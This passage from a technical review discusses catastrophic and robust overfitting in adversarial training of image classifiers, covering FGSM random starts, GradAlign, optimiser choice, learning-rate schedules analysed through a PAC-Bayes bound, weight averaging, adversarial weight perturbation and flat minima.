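With a random start and a step of a times the perturbation radius, the length of the perturbation relative to full-length FGSM is 0.82 for a = 1, 0.89 for a = 1.25 and 1 for a = 2. At a = 2 the perturbation always ends in a corner of the allowed box, which fits the collapse at a step of 16/255 in the table. A further experiment used plain FGSM with a step of 7/255, about the length that a random start produces at a = 1.25. With early stopping, robust accuracy was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for full-length FGSM.

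Shortening the perturbations, as a random start does, only postpones the collapse. In the 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, a random start raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy against PGD was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that in longer runs a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70.

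*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start lets a network recover after a collapse has begun. Its experiment trained a network with plain FGSM, switching to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network collapsed and recovered several times and remained robust, while the ordinary random-start run failed after about 15,000 batches. This shows that a random start is unnecessary if something else restores a useful attack direction.

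Neither explanation accounts for all the later results. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), one successful variant, N-FGSM, removes the clipping and strengthens the perturbation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that perturbations must be short. Other variants learn a starting perturbation for each image or reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. The paper concludes that these methods do not adequately explain how the collapse happens.

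### Enforcing local linearity

Robustness and gradient alignment drop at the same time, which does not show which caused the other, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion intervened on alignment directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty proportional to 1 minus the cosine between the gradients at the image and at a random point nearby. FGSM training with this penalty did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any radius up to 16/255, in further tests at 24/255 and 32/255, or when training ran for 200 epochs. This is good evidence that loss of local linearity is a necessary step in the collapse, at least on these datasets, although the penalty may affect the network in other ways.

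GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower, which uses up much of the time FGSM saves. Early stopping takes less compute but gives a less robust network. At a perturbation size of 16/255, stopping random-start FGSM training before it collapsed gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

Two-step PGD also collapsed at larger radii, as did "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. So a few extra steps make a collapse less likely but do not rule it out. On ImageNet, FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, FGSM with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet runs over several seeds, so this reversal could be due to chance.

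GradAlign prevented the collapse but not robust overfitting. Networks trained with it for more than 30 epochs became slightly less robust on test images, which suggests that the two problems have different causes.

### Bad gradients and a rougher landscape

In the cubic example, the gradient is misleading because the attack misses the worst perturbation. Latorre and colleagues' counterexample in the first section shows that even an exact attack can give a bad direction when several perturbations tie for worst. To fix this, they collect several strong perturbations, compute the weight gradient at each, and use the shortest vector among all weighted averages of those gradients. For the function |θ| at θ = 0, the gradients are 1 and −1, so the shortest average is zero and the weights stay at the minimum. This method can fix the cubic example only if the attack also finds δ = 1.

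The loss is also harder to minimise near ties. In a linear classifier under ℓ∞ attack, when a weight changes sign, the worst perturbation of its coordinate changes by 2ε for every example at once. With exponential loss, the gradient for that weight therefore jumps by 2εR, where R is the robust loss. With a constant learning rate, the weight can keep crossing zero until R becomes small.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) found that larger perturbation radii made the loss of deep networks more sharply curved and its gradients more scattered, and made it harder for the networks to leave a poor starting region. Varying the radius during training helped. The radius therefore affects both which fits count as robust and how easily training can find one.

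### Gradient descent and sign descent

In the earlier MNIST experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues with one-hidden-layer networks, sign descent beat gradient descent by about four percentage points in robust test accuracy, although both fitted the 250 training images perfectly. In convolutional networks, gradient descent did better, and its advantage was generally larger with fewer training images or a larger perturbation radius. These networks had offsets, so the margin theorem for adversarial training did not apply to them.

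The experiment changed the optimiser, so we can fairly say that the optimiser affected the result, but it is harder to show that a preference for a particular margin was the cause. Sign descent also takes a different route early in training and fits the data at a different speed, and either could affect the final network. Testing the margin explanation would require comparing networks at the same robust training loss and checking whether their margins predict their test errors.

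Because of the reversal, the experiments also do not show that either optimiser is better in general. Tsilivis and colleagues did not find the reversal surprising, because they had already seen that changing how a linear model is parameterised can change the bias of the same algorithm, but they had no theory that predicted which optimiser would be better for the convolutional networks. Experiments with 250 images and three seeds cannot show how large the effect would be on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where training uses small random batches, momentum and a changing learning rate.

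Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that robust overfitting may occur when an optimiser's bias takes effect late in training. Robust overfitting did not occur in the small network trained with sign descent, which fits this idea. Switching optimisers just before robust test error starts to rise would be a more direct test.

### What the learning rate does to the weights

Robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 typically begins soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, try to explain this with a bound that changes during training. It is a PAC-Bayes bound, which applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a distribution Q. With high probability, its expected robust loss on new data is at most

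expected robust training loss + KL(Q‖P)/β + a constant.

Here P is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, KL measures how far Q is from P, and β sets the balance between the terms. Xu and Zhang take Q to be the distribution of the weights after t steps of stochastic gradient descent. The weights are random because each step uses a random batch.

They approximate Q by a Gaussian and the loss by a quadratic function near a reference point. Let hᵢ be the curvature of the robust training loss in direction i, and sᵢ² the variance of the weights in that direction. The two parts of the bound that matter most in their account are then

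½ Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ² and −(1/2β) Σᵢ ln sᵢ².

The first is the extra training loss from random movement of the weights, which is larger when they move in sharply curved directions. The second comes from the KL term and grows as the distribution narrows.

If the learning rate α stays fixed for long enough, the random movement settles to a steady level. With momentum κ and a gradient-noise variance of vᵢ, this level satisfies

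hᵢsᵢ² = (α/(1 − κ)) · vᵢ/(2 − αhᵢ/(1 + κ)).

The denominator must be positive, so the curvature must stay below 2(1 + κ)/α. With the usual momentum of κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of α = 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A large learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions. After each cut, Xu and Zhang update the variances step by step until they settle again.

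As a further approximation, the calculation assumes that the curvature and gradient noise share the same principal directions. Checks on CIFAR-10 supported this assumption for adversarial training, but less so late in standard training. The calculation also ignores how the worst perturbation shifts with the weights when computing curvature, and it tracks only the 20 directions of highest curvature.

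### What the measurements explain

Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with an ℓ∞ perturbation radius of 8/255. They lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 and to 0.001 at epoch 150. Before epoch 100, curvature and gradient noise were small. Between epochs 100 and 150, the leading curvatures grew about fourfold and the noise variances about doubled, while robust training loss kept falling and robust test error rose.

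On this account, the first cut in the learning rate immediately reduces the random movement of the weights, which explains the brief improvement in robust test error. The smaller learning rate then lets training enter sharper regions, and the first term of the bound gradually rises again.

However, most of that rise should come from the noise according to the formula above, because curvature appears only in the denominator and has little effect far below the stability limit. At a learning rate of 0.01, increasing curvature from 20 to 80 raises hᵢsᵢ² by only a fifth, while doubling the noise doubles it. The first term also dropped sharply at the second cut, yet robust test accuracy fell further during the final stage, so that term alone cannot explain the level of robust error.

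Xu and Zhang also compared batches of 64, 128 and 256 images. Larger batches greatly reduced gradient noise and hardly changed curvature, but they led to a larger late decline in robustness. Outside the denominator, the learning rate and the noise appear in the formula only as a product, so reducing either changes each term of the bound in the same way. Yet Xu and Zhang say that cutting the learning rate improves robustness through the first term, while the lower noise of large batches harms it through the second. The bound cannot be used to predict which effect will be larger. Larger batches also mean fewer updates per epoch, which complicates the comparison.

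Tracking only 20 directions makes the second term look small. With β = √50,000, as in Xu and Zhang's diagnostics, a tenfold reduction in variance adds about 0.005 to the bound per direction, or 0.1 for 20 directions. The network has about 11 million weights, so if the variance fell tenfold in even 1% of all directions, this term would rise by more than 500, far above any realistic loss. Xu and Zhang say that the 20-direction figures are meant to track trends, not estimate the full bound. They are useful for comparing training runs but do not certify robustness.

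Xu and Zhang also saw curvature rise on CIFAR-100, in a larger residual network, with TRADES and on a small subset of ImageNet. Larger radii gave higher curvature and worse robust test error. Curvature rose less when the learning-rate schedule had only one cut. In standard training, curvature rose at a learning rate of 0.01 but dropped close to zero at 0.001, so a small learning rate does not by itself force training into sharp regions.

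Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training is different because a low adversarial loss requires high curvature. This is not true in general, because in a linear classifier that can fit the data robustly, the robust exponential loss and its curvature both go to zero as the weights grow. In their derivation for ℓ∞ attacks, the added curvature also comes only from input coordinates where the loss gradient is exactly zero, which should be rare. The evidence for sharpening in deep networks is more convincing than their explanation for it.

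### Averaging and perturbing the weights

Averaging the weights from many training steps can remove much of the random movement around a good solution, which helps if that movement is harmful. For a quadratic loss, the average lies close to the centre of the movement. Averaging m independent copies of the weights divides both the variance and the first term of the bound by m, without lowering the learning rate. Weights from consecutive steps are strongly correlated, so the actual benefit is smaller. Averaging also cannot help if the centre moves towards a less robust solution, which may be why it only partly alleviates robust overfitting.

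Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu, Xia and Wang introduced in 2020, instead changes the objective. Each update first perturbs the inputs, then moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the loss on those inputs. It computes the gradient at the moved weights and applies the resulting update to the original ones. In effect, the method minimises

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of R(θ + v),

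where v is the weight perturbation and ρ limits its size. Near a minimum with curvature h in its sharpest direction, this adds about ½hρ² to the loss. The method therefore favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the robust loss.

Xu and Zhang confirm experimentally that weight perturbation suppresses the late rise in both curvature and gradient noise, and they report a smaller robust generalisation gap. But the robust training loss stays higher than in ordinary adversarial training. They suspect that the method penalises too many directions, including some that the network needs in order to learn robust features. They propose penalising curvature more selectively, but have not tested this.

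### Flatness as a measurement and as a cause

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) measured how much the robust loss changes under random and worst-case changes to the weights. Across many training methods, flatter networks, whose loss changed less, tended to have better robust generalisation. Flatness also declined during training as robust overfitting set in, so early stopping selected a flatter network.

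Curvature measurements need to account for the scale of the weights. In a two-layer ReLU network, multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but increases the curvature with respect to the second layer's weights a hundredfold. Raw curvature can therefore change without any change in robustness. Stutz and colleagues designed their measures to avoid this problem.

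A correlation across methods does not show that flatness causes robustness, because the methods differ in many other ways. Within a single run, training time, training loss and flatness all change together. Weight perturbation is an intervention, and its success shows that training a network to resist weight changes can improve robustness on new data. But it doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, because it also makes the network fit the training set less closely. A fairer test would compare networks trained with and without weight perturbation at the same robust training loss.

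Flatness may not be the only way to improve robustness. Xu and Zhang found that adversarial training with extra unlabelled images usually lowered robust test error but reduced curvature less consistently than weight perturbation did. They also cite a 2023 comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which none of the many proposed measures, including flatness, reliably predicted robust generalisation on its own.
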